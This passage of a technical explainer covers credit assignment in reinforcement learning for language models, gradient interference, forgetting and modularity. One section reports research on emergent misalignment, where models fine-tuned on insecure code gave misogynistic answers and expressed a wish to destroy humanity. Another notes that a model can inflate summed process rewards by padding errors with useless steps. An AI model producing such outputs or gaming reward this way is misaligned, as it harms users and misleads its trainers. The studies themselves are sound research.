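where clip keeps ρ within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops getting a push once it is 20% more likely than before, and one with a negative advantage once it is 20% less likely. Many versions also penalise the model for moving far from a reference model.

PPO computes advantages with GAE, using value estimates from a second network called a critic. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports that the critic and its optimizer need 112 GB of memory for a model with 7 billion parameters.

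Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. GRPO gives every token in an answer that answer's advantage and then uses PPO's clipped rule. If all four answers get the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

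GRPO can therefore discourage a correct step. Suppose the problem is (3 + 4) × 5. Three answers start with 3 + 4 = 7, then multiply incorrectly and fail. The fourth works out 15 + 20 = 35 and succeeds. The step 3 + 4 = 7 appears only in failed answers, so it gets −0.58 each time.

Over many groups this mostly averages out. Some answers that start with 3 + 4 = 7 will succeed, and a step's average credit depends on how much it changes the chance of success (dividing by the standard deviation distorts this a little). The main problem is therefore noise, as it was for broadcast scores, and it gets worse as answers get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this problem, reports an average of about 23,000 tokens for one model's answers to competition mathematics. Software agents in one set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If an agent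 runs one wrong command near the start of such a task, dozens of sensible later commands can get a negative advantage.

### Judging each step of an answer

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, and training can use these scores as credit. People or automatic methods can label the steps that the model learns from. According to Zhang, one automatic method, Math-Shepherd, samples several continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer.

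If training adds up the scores of each step, a solution with an error can get more reward than a correct one. For example, a solution with three steps that score 0.9 and one that scores 0.1 gets 2.8, but a correct solution with two steps that score 0.9 gets only 1.8. The model can then increase its reward by adding safe, useless steps around an error. A method called PURE uses the lowest score instead, which gives the first solution 0.1 and the second 0.9.

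VinePPO estimates the value of a point in an answer by having the language model continue from there K times (nine by default) and averaging the rewards, so it doesn't need a separate scoring model. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. If three of nine continuations succeed when started just before a step, and eight of nine succeed when started just after it, every token in that step gets an advantage of about +0.56.

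Zhang gives a different formula for VinePPO, the final reward minus the value before the token. The two formulas differ in the same way as λ = 1 and λ = 0 in the table above, and only the original paper's formula prevents an earlier step from getting credit for a later one.

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO on school and competition mathematics problems, using models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The methods differed only in how they estimated values, and the researchers had tuned the settings for PPO. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy for both models on both sets of problems. On the competition problems, its updates took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and twice as long for the large one. It still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the small model and two-thirds for the large one.

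They also checked the critic's value estimates, using 256 continuations from each point as the truth. For most of training, PPO's critic was hardly better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. A critic this poor at comparing steps gives PPO little advantage over GRPO, which treats all steps alike, and this helps explain why GRPO can compete with PPO.

### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

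Branching is expensive when each continuation involves a website or other software. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, noticed that agents working on the same task often pass through the same state anyway. Their method, GiGPO, collects all the actions that the agents took from a repeated state and compares the discounted returns that followed:

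advantage of an action = advantage of its episode + ω × advantage among actions from the same state

where ω is a weight, set to 1 in their experiments.

In their example, one shopping agent clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right item and succeeds. Another agent clicks "Next Page" on the same results page and fails. If γ is 0.95 and the reward comes with the right click, the returns are 1 for the right item, 0.90 for the wrong item and 0 for "Next Page". Subtracting their mean gives +0.37, +0.27 and −0.63. The order is right, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

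Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. All the methods used the same settings, and the success rates are averages over three runs:

| Model and task | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.2% |
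| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 66.1% | 75.2% |

These are large gains for almost no extra computation, since the comparisons added about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. But the gains depend on states repeating. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the groups contained at least two visits to the same state. If no state repeats, only the episode's advantage remains, as in GRPO.

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, point out that repeats are much rarer for agents that work through a computer's command line, where nearly every observation can be unique. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with several methods. GiGPO did worse than GSPO, a relative of GRPO that has no step-level credit, on seven of nine groups of tasks. Their own method, which compares commands with a similar grammatical structure, beat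 GSPO on eight of the nine. These results fit their explanation that unique observations make repeats rare, but they ran only four attempts per task with at most six steps each, which would also have made repeats less likely.

### Using what happened afterwards

Hindsight methods assign credit after the result is known, by comparing how often an action occurs in successful attempts with how often it occurs overall. Suppose an agent opens a drawer in 50% of all its attempts but in 80% of its successful ones. By Bayes' rule, attempts in which it opens the drawer succeed 1.6 times as often as average. If it opened the drawer in 50% of successful attempts too, the action would get no credit. Zhang describes HCAPO, which applies this idea to language-model agents and has the model itself judge past actions.

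But records of past attempts can't always reveal an action's effect. Zhang proves this with a simple case, which we can illustrate with an agent that uses a search tool in half of its attempts and a calculator in the other half, and always succeeds. The record leaves out a hint that told the agent which tool to use. Search might always work while the calculator works only when the hint recommends it, or the reverse might be true. The record is identical in both cases, so it can't show which tool is better. Going back to the same state, including the hint, and trying both tools would settle the matter, which is the main reason to trust branching over a judgement made from a log.

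Other methods use hindsight to give each token its own credit. In SERL, a 2026 method, the teacher is a frozen copy of the model that also sees how the environment responded to the action. For each token, the algorithm calculates

Δ = log probability from the teacher − log probability from the student

If the agent typed "open drawer" and the response was "Nothing happens", the teacher may give "drawer" a lower probability than the student did, so Δ is negative. In a failed episode, that token then gets more of the blame. SERL multiplies the episode's advantage by e^Δ in a good episode and e^(−Δ) in a bad one, with a cap of 5. The adjustment fades out over the first 50 training steps.

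### When action credit and token credit conflict

*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed that the way credit is spread over the tokens within each action can undo the original assignment of credit to actions.

One cause is the multipliers a teacher gives to tokens. If an action has a credit of 1 and its three tokens get multipliers of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1, the action's average credit becomes 1.3. The multipliers were supposed to change only how much each token counts relative to the others, but they also make the whole action count for more. In SERL, the average multiplier differed from 1 by more than 10% for 28% of actions.

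The other cause is length. Training usually averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so an action with more tokens contributes more to it. For example, a six-token action with a credit of 0.6 per token contributes 3.6 in total, while a more useful three-token action with a credit of 1 per token contributes 3.

The FACTOR method sets each action's credit before weighting individual tokens. The credit is a TD error, and on some tasks the first value is the group's average reward. If that first value is 0.25, the later values are 0.5 and 0.9, and the agent succeeds with a reward of 1, the three actions get 0.25, 0.4 and 0.1. These add up to 0.75, the advantage of the whole episode. The teacher can then shift credit between the tokens of an action, but its multipliers must average 1. FACTOR averages the loss within each action before averaging across actions, so an action's length doesn't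 affect its weight in the loss.

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model three times with each combination of method and averaging. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of science experiments. The success rates were:

| Method | How it averages the loss | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | Over all tokens | 88.5% | 78.6% | 42.3% |
| SERL | Within each action first | 89.8% | 80.0% | 44.7% |
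| FACTOR | Over all tokens | 90.3% | 80.4% | 45.1% |
| FACTOR | Within each action first | 92.0% | 82.4% | 48.9% |

FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL, because it estimates values partly by branching. FACTOR kept most of its lead when SERL got the same computing time. Replacing the separate credit for each action with one uniform credit lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.5 points. The teacher's token weights helped on WebShop and ScienceWorld but not on ALFWorld.

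The argument about length is weaker than the results. An action's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so longer actions also contribute more terms in REINFORCE. Averaging over all tokens only rescales that sum, whereas averaging within each action departs from the exact policy gradient. Averaging within each action helped in every comparison here, but this doesn't mean that the usual average over all tokens is a mistake.

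In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a bigger conflict when they added turn advantages to token advantages. Suppose a turn has an advantage of 0.2 and its three tokens have −0.6, −0.2 and −0.4. Adding them gives −0.4, 0 and −0.2, so the update discourages a turn that was better than average. VETTA first subtracts the tokens' mean of −0.4 from each token's advantage. Adding the turn's 0.2 then gives 0, 0.4 and 0.2, which average to the turn's advantage.

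On WebShop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 67.4% of the time when trained with token credit alone and 59.8% with turn credit alone. Adding the two directly gave 55.0%, which was worse than using either alone, and the centred version gave 72.8%. The size of these gaps is uncertain, because repeated tests of a trained model don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

Agents usually write out their reasoning before they act, which makes the effect of length much larger. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that actions made up less than 16% of the tokens in every environment they measured. For a 3-billion-parameter model playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the share was 3.9%. They reduced the weight of reasoning tokens in the loss and increased the weight of action tokens where a frozen model was uncertain. With PPO, success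 in Sokoban rose from 26.2% to 37.5%, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model went from 16.2% to 81.4% on Sudoku.

The researchers explain this by saying that the useful training signal is concentrated in the actions. Their evidence is that uncertainty about action tokens correlated (0.54) with how much rewards varied between attempts, and uncertainty about reasoning tokens did not. But a correlation with one measure of uncertainty doesn't show that the reasoning didn't matter, since the reasoning affects which action the model chooses.

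### Credited tokens and changed weights

All these methods decide how much credit each token gets. They don't decide which weights change. A language model uses the same weights for every token, and the update adds up the contributions of all of them:

change in weights = learning rate × sum over tokens of (advantage × gradient of the token's log probability)

Tokens with equal advantages can have very different effects on training. The gradient of the chosen token's log probability with respect to its logit (the model's score for the token before it calculates probabilities) is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 50% and 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%. So although GRPO gives all the tokens in an answer the same advantage, the predictable ones have little influence. This probably makes uniform credit less harmful than it looks.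 It also means that reasoning that makes up 96% of the text may not supply 96% of the gradient.

A model with two weights shows the effect of sharing a weight between tokens. The probability of each chosen token is σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ is the logistic function. Both weights start at zero, so every probability starts at 0.5. The first token has the input (1, 1) and the second has (1, 0), so both tokens use w₁ but only the first uses w₂. The learning rate is 0.2.

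If the first token gets a credit of 1 and the second gets 0, both weights rise to 0.1. The first token's probability rises to 0.55, and the second's rises to 0.525 even though it got no credit. If the second token gets −1 instead, the two contributions to w₁ cancel and only w₂ changes. The first token's probability then rises to 0.525, and the second's stays at 0.5. A token's credit determines its contribution to the update, but its new probability depends on the contributions of every token that shares its weights.

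## Why does training on one task change behaviour on another?

In the last example, a token that got no credit became more probable because it shared a weight with a token that got credit. Whole tasks can affect each other in the same way, through the weights they share. Whether training on one task helps or harms another depends on whether their gradients point in similar or opposing directions.

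### The dot product of two gradients

Suppose tasks A and B have losses L_A and L_B, with gradients g_A and g_B at the current weights. A step of gradient descent on A changes the weights by −η · g_A, where η is the learning rate. Multiplying each weight's change by B's gradient and adding up the products, as in the first section, gives

change in L_B ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

where g_A · g_B is the dot product, the sum over all weights of A's gradient times B's gradient.

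If the loss gradients for tasks A and B are g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−1, 2), their dot product is −3 + 2 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient step on A therefore lowers A's loss by about 1 and raises B's by about 0.1. The change to the first weight adds 0.3 to B's loss, and the change to the second subtracts 0.2.

Positive transfer follows the same rule. If g_B were (1, 2), the dot product would be 5, and the step on A would lower B's loss by about 0.5 without any training on B.

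The side effect also depends on the update rule, which determines how far each weight moves. With the same learning rate, Adam's first step would lower both weights by 0.1, whatever the sizes of their gradients. B's loss would then change by (−1)(−0.1) + 2(−0.1) = −0.1. So with the original gradients, a step on A raises B's loss under gradient descent but lowers it under Adam.

### Why gradients overlap

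A weight's gradient is the activity entering it times the error at the unit it feeds, so for one example from A and one from B, the dot product over all the weights in a layer is

(activities for A · activities for B) × (errors for A · errors for B)

and the contributions of all the layers add up. Two examples affect each other through a layer only if their activities overlap and their errors overlap as well.

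This explains the side effects in the two-weight example from the first section. Training on (2, 0) changed the output for (2, 1), where the dot product of the inputs is 4, but not for (0, 2), where it is zero. After a ReLU layer no activity is negative, so the dot product of two examples' activities can't be negative. Whether the examples help or harm each other through the next layer therefore depends on whether their errors agree.

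A network could keep training on one task from changing its behaviour on another by using separate units for every example, but then nothing it learned from one example would help with another. Language models instead use the same weights for every topic. Rewarding only a model's answers can also alter its written reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

### Catastrophic forgetting

McCloskey and Cohen's *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989) showed how severe interference can be. They trained a small network with backpropagation on 17 addition facts involving the number one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on 17 facts involving the number two. After one pass through the new facts, its answers to the old ones were often closer to a wrong number than to the right one. Even its answers to 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 got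 worse, although those facts were in both sets. Changing the number of hidden units or the learning rate didn't solve the problem.

The dot-product rule explains only part of how training on B changes behaviour on A. When a network has finished learning A, the gradient of A's loss is close to zero, so the first small step on B barely changes that loss. The gradient grows as the weights move away, but training no longer includes examples of A, so this gradient isn't used to move them back. If A's loss has a curvature of 10 along some weight, moving that weight by 0.1 raises the loss by ½ · 10 · 0.1² = 0.05, and moving it by 1 raises the loss by 5.

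Mixing examples of task A into the later training restores the gradient that favours good performance on A. But this requires keeping data for every earlier task, which becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows.

### How much do language models forget?

Large language models are trained in several stages, and later stages could make them forget much of what they learned earlier. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) tested for forgetting in almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 benchmarks. Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model that loses one fact and gains another keeps the same average. The paper therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it, and subtracted an estimate of how many of these changes came from guessing.

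Most training stages caused low to moderate forgetting, with exceptions such as a family of models trained on code reasoning, which had much more. Instruction tuning and training on reasoning damaged knowledge of facts and culture the most, but often improved performance in mathematics.

These figures probably include some answers the models hadn't forgotten. The code-reasoning models sometimes gave a number when the test required a letter, or put the answer inside a program. The correction for guessing may also be too small. Suppose a model knows the answers to the same questions before and after training, guesses the rest, and scores 60% both times on a test with four options. Guessing alone would change 10% of its answers from right to wrong, but the correction would subtract only about 5%.

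Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, looked at a wider range of behaviour, including whether models kept to a format, worked in other languages and gave complete answers. They trained seven models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data. Instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, lowered their measures by 12.66% on average. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered them by only 2.71% under matched conditions. (GRPO's average was similar to DPO's in a smaller test.)

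The damage was uneven. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on general knowledge and on following instructions, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. But some of what Thede and colleagues counted as forgetting isn't clearly harmful. For example, shorter answers, which many users might prefer, lowered the score for verbosity.

They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small added matrix for each layer. The matrix's rank limits the number of independent directions in which the layer's weights can change. Lower ranks reduced forgetting, but the models learned less law. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones had the same drawback.

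### Removing the conflict between gradients

Instead of limiting all changes, an algorithm can remove only the part of an update that conflicts with another task. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced a method called PCGrad for training on several tasks at once. If the dot product of two gradients is negative, it replaces g_A with

g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) × g_B

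In the example, g_A · g_B is −1 and |g_B|² is 5, so the new gradient is (3, 1) + 0.2 · (−1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4). Its dot product with g_B is −2.8 + 2.8 = 0, so a small descent step using it leaves B's loss unchanged to first order. The step lowers A's loss by about 0.98 instead of 1.

PCGrad also projects B's gradient, which becomes (−0.7, 2.1), and then adds the two projected gradients to get (2.1, 3.5). The result lowers both losses, but so would the sum of the original gradients, (2, 3). Yu and colleagues point out that conflict alone isn't a problem. In their theory, it does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply.

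If A's gradient is ten times larger, (30, 10), the plain sum is (29, 12), and a step along it raises B's loss by about 0.5. PCGrad's sum is (27.3, 16.1), and a step along it lowers B's loss by about 0.49. Yu and colleagues report that PCGrad improved results on their multi-task reinforcement learning problems by more than 30 percentage points.

PCGrad needs current data and a separate gradient for every task, so it takes more computation and can't be used when the old data is gone. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero and learning stops, even if the combined loss could still fall. With more than two tasks, the result depends on the order of the projections. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad works well only if this order is random, and suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may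 therefore not always be right.

### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) doesn't need the old data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, estimated how much each weight mattered to task A and then made the important ones harder to change. While the network learns B, it minimises

L_B + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (w_i − w_i*)²

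Here w_i* is the weight's value after learning A, F_i is its importance, and λ sets how strongly to protect A. F_i is the weight's entry in the Fisher information, roughly the average squared gradient of the network's log probabilities. Near a minimum, F_i matches the curvature of A's loss, so the penalty estimates how much changing the weight would increase that loss.

For example, suppose A is fully learned with both weights at 0, and its loss is ½(10·w₁² + 0.1·w₂²). Task B needs the weights to add up to 1, with a loss of ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². With λ = 1, training on B ends here:

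| Penalty | w₁ | w₂ | Rise in A's loss | B's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 0 |
| The same for both weights (5.05) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| EWC (10 and 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

Protecting both weights equally prevents most of the forgetting of task A but also most of the learning of task B. EWC does better because it lets training on B change the weight that matters little for A.

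Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern when a network learned a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks. An equal penalty prevented it from learning new ones properly, while EWC let it do well on both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title, also found that the network forgot much less with EWC but learned new tasks slightly less well.

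Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested EWC on sets of ten Atari games, where playing every game at human level or better earned the maximum total score of 10. An agent trained the ordinary way never scored above 1. The agent with EWC learned several games, though it did worse than ten separate networks would have. It also had the help of stored recent experiences for each game and a few game-specific parameters.

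An experiment by Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggests why EWC fell short. They trained an agent on a single game, then added noise only to combinations of weights that had no effect according to the Fisher information. The agent's score still fell, by as much as it did when they added noise to each weight in proportion to how unimportant it seemed. So EWC fails to protect some weights that the old task still needs.

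### After many steps

A projection guarantees a zero dot product only at the current weights. If B's loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight, the projected step moves that weight by −0.28 and raises B's loss by ½ · 10 · 0.28² = 0.39. With a small learning rate and a new projection at every step, these errors are much smaller, but they can still add up over thousands of steps. Projecting with an old gradient of B protects B's loss even less, because B's gradient changes as the weights do.

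EWC keeps its penalty throughout training, but it measures importance at the old solution, so the estimate becomes less reliable as the weights move away. It also treats each weight separately. Suppose performance on task A depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would do no harm, but EWC penalises it. Raising both by that amount would do twice as much damage as EWC estimates.

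### Emergent misalignment

Neither method protects behaviour that nobody thought to include among the tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a case of this, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 ordinary requests for code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security vulnerabilities. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Some of the answers were misogynistic, and some expressed a wish to destroy humanity.

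Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give Betley and colleagues' rates of misaligned answers as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Drake and Eberstadt got 6.6% when they repeated the experiment with the Qwen model.

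Training on insecure code doesn't always make a model misaligned in general. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that this effect didn't appear when Betley and colleagues trained on the same kind of insecure code but had the user request it for educational purposes. It also didn't appear when they trained on secure code.

### Is a general change easier to learn?

A model trained to give bad answers on one topic could learn to give them only on that topic, or it could become worse in general. Both would fit the training data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that the general change lowers the loss more efficiently and is more stable, which would explain why the model also gets worse on other topics.

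A small example shows how training on bad medical advice could make a model give harmful answers on other topics. Let the model's tendency to give bad medical advice be 2g + m, where the weight g affects harmful answers on every topic and m affects only medical ones. Both start at zero, and training has to bring the total to 1. Gradient descent moves g twice as fast as m and stops at g = 0.4 and m = 0.2. Changing m alone would also work, but the weights would have to move more than twice as far. The tendency to give harmful answers on other topics, 2g, rises to 0.8, although every training example was medical. The example assumes that the model already has a weight with a strong effect on harmful answers across topics, and the theory depends on real models having something similar.

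Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by looking at the training loss. In most of their runs, a lower loss on the narrow data came with more misalignment elsewhere. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a run with a lower loss but better alignment. They found a few such differences, but these shrank as they collected more answers and were probably noise.

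This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Anything that builds up during training would correlate with a lower loss, and changing the schedule does little to steer a model towards a narrow solution. Ordinary forgetting of safety training could also contribute. Zhang and colleagues found that even training on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted answers caused more.

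But forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Drake and Eberstadt measured how far fine-tuning moved a model's internal activity back towards its state before instruction tuning. Models trained on secure code moved back about as far as models trained on insecure code, but only some of the models trained on insecure code became misaligned.

Whether training on a narrow dataset caused general misalignment depended on the training method. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA, but only 0.3% after full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. However, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced 22% misaligned answers, compared with 1% for good advice.

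Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure code separately, so training uses a general tendency that the model already has. They varied the rank of the adapter to test this:

| Rank | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Misalignment fell, as expected. The evidence that larger adapters learned a narrow skill instead is much weaker, because the rate of insecure code stayed low and didn't rise steadily. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also showed no peak at low ranks, which capacity alone doesn't explain.

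They also looked for the general tendency by comparing the model's internal activity during misaligned and aligned answers. The difference gives a direction in that activity, and removing it from a misaligned model cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But when they pushed the model away from this direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Pushing the model in random directions had no such effect. The direction clearly affects how the model behaves, but blocking it during training can make the broad change worse.

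## When can two learned functions be changed independently?

If a learning algorithm could correct one function without changing the others, designers wouldn't have to list in advance the behaviour they wanted to protect. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) formally defines this property and gives a way to check an algorithm for it without training anything.

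In one example, three people make burritos in a restaurant kitchen. Colette heats the tortillas, Remy adds the meat and Alfredo wraps the burrito. One day the meat makes customers ill, and they write angry reviews. Remy should replace the meat, perhaps with tofu, but Colette should keep heating tortillas as before because the restaurant also needs them for quesadillas. If the reviews changed how all three worked, Colette and Alfredo would have to relearn things they had been doing correctly.

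### One bad result for one action

Suppose an agent chooses between three actions, A, B and C. A softmax policy stores a logit z for each action and turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all the actions j)

If the agent takes an action and gets a return G, the REINFORCE rule changes the logits as follows:

chosen action: change in z = learning rate × G × (1 − p)

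every other action: change in z = − learning rate × G × p

With three equally likely actions and a return of −1 for A, the changes are proportional to −2/3, +1/3 and +1/3. A Q-table, which stores a separate value for each action in each state, changes only A's entry. If all its entries start at zero, the two methods compare like this (every number is multiplied by the learning rate):

| What the agent stores | Change for A | Change for B | Change for C |
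|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax logits | −2/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| Q-table entries | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In this case the difference doesn't affect the softmax policy's behaviour, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A change of (−2/3, +1/3, +1/3) therefore has the same effect as (−1, 0, 0).

A bad result for A changes the relative probabilities of B and C when they start out unequal. If the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a return of −1 for A changes their logits by −0.5, +0.4 and +0.1. With a learning rate of 1, B goes from 4 times as likely as C to 5.4 times as likely, although the agent has learned nothing about either of them. Averaging over many attempts doesn't remove this effect. If A always returns −1 and the other actions always return 0, the average changes are −0.25, +0.2 and +0.05, so B still becomes more likely relative to C.

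The values of B and C in the Q-table don't change, but the agent may still choose B or C more often because A's value is now lower. Independence in this sense applies only to the stored functions, not to a choice that depends on comparing them.

### Measuring shared information

Entries in a table are separate, but it's less clear what independence means for neural networks. Chang and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity, a measure from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A list of a million random coin flips has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it.

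The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is the length saved by describing them together:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

If x is a list of a million coin flips and y is the same list in reverse, K(x), K(y) and K(x, y) are each about a million bits, so x and y share about a million bits. If y is instead a list of a million new flips, K(x, y) is about two million bits, so x and y share almost no bits.

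The conditional version gives the program access to a third string, z:

I(x : y | z) = K(x | z) + K(y | z) − K(x, y | z)

If z is the original list of flips, the list and its reverse share almost no information given z, because a short program can produce either one from z. All these equations hold only up to a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the strings, so "zero" information means an amount below some fixed limit.

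With this measure, static modularity means that no two functions in a system share information:

I(f_j : f_k) = 0 for every pair of different functions

Here f_j is the complete description of function j, including its weights. Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf proposed this definition of independence in 2010 for systems whose parts don't change. Two networks with separately drawn random weights satisfy it, but two functions that share a hidden layer don't, because a joint description needs to include that layer only once.

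After training on the same experiences, even separate networks would usually share information. Chang and colleagues therefore measure what the functions share once we already know the system's previous state. Dynamic modularity means that

I(new f_j : new f_k | x, f) = 0 for every pair of different functions

where f stands for all the functions before the update and x for the record of what happened, including the states, actions and rewards.

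This leads to a condition on credit assignment. Let δ₁ to δ_T be the credit signals for the functions used at steps 1 to T. The modularity constraint is

I(δ₁, …, δ_T | x, f) = 0

The constraint means that, given x and f, describing all the credit signals together takes as much information as describing each one separately. Chang and colleagues prove that dynamic modularity holds at every update if and only if the functions start out statically modular and the credit signals satisfy this constraint. Dependent credit signals would link the functions again even if their starting weights were separate.

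The proof assumes that the update rule changes each function using only that function's credit signal. This holds for plain gradient descent but not for global-norm gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks all gradients when their combined length is too large. With clipping, a large gradient for one function can reduce the updates to all the others.

The constraint also differs from the zero dot product that PCGrad produces. For example, a long list of random numbers (g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄, …) has a zero dot product with the list (−g₂, g₁, −g₄, g₃, …), but a short program can compute either list from the other, so they share nearly all their information.

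### Checking an algorithm from its diagram

No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can check the constraint directly. Chang and colleagues replace it with a test on a diagram of the learning algorithm. Every quantity in the calculation is a node, and arrows lead to it from the quantities used to compute it. The modularity criterion is that x and f must block every path between any two credit signals. The rules for blocking a path are known as d-separation:

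- If a path runs through m in a chain (a → m → b) or a fork (a ← m → b), knowing m blocks it.
- If two arrows meet at m (a → m ← b), the path is blocked unless we know m or something computed from m.

An algorithm fails the test if its credit calculation contains an intermediate quantity that feeds two credit signals and isn't part of x or f. That quantity is the middle of a fork, and since we don't know it, the path between the two signals stays open. Deriving the constraint from the diagram also requires an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out coincidental independence between quantities that the diagram connects.

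For reinforcement learning, Chang and colleagues treat an agent as a set of functions, one for each action. Each function computes a bid for its action, which can be a probability or a Q-value, and a fixed rule then selects an action from the bids. The results for the main types of algorithm are:

| Algorithm | What links the credit signals? | Do the actions have separate parameters? | Dynamic modularity |
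|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients, including PPO | The sum in the softmax | Usually not | No |
| Multi-step returns | A sum of rewards or advantages used at several steps | In a table, yes | No |
| One-step Q-learning in a table | Nothing, if no state repeats | Yes | Yes |
| One-step Q-learning with one shared network | Nothing, if no state repeats | No | No |
| One-step learning with a network per action | Nothing, if no state repeats | Yes | Yes |

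A one-step method updates only the function for the chosen action, using the reward and the value of the next state. If two steps lead to the same state, their credit signals are linked because both use that state's value. The result for one-step methods therefore requires an acyclic sequence.

A chain of actions shows what a multi-step return does. Suppose an agent has learned to take A, then B, then C for a final reward of 1, so the value of each of these actions is 1. Then C stops earning the reward. The agent repeats the sequence three times before trying anything else, all other actions have a value of zero, and the learning rate is 0.5. If each update uses the values from before that attempt, the values of A, B and C become:

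| After failed attempt | Monte Carlo | One-step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0.75, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.875, 0.5, 0.125 |

Monte Carlo learning lowers all three values at once, although only C has stopped working. One-step learning leaves A and B unchanged on the first attempt, but by the third, the drop in C's value has lowered theirs too. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic modularity guarantees independence only within a single update, and learning a new task takes many updates.

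Independent credit can still go to the wrong function. In the kitchen, Alfredo wraps the burrito after Remy adds the meat, so when the reviews arrive, a one-step method would first lower the value of wrapping, and would lower the value of adding the meat only in a later update. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Kaushik, Levine and colleagues tell the story with the meat going in last, which suits one-step learning better.

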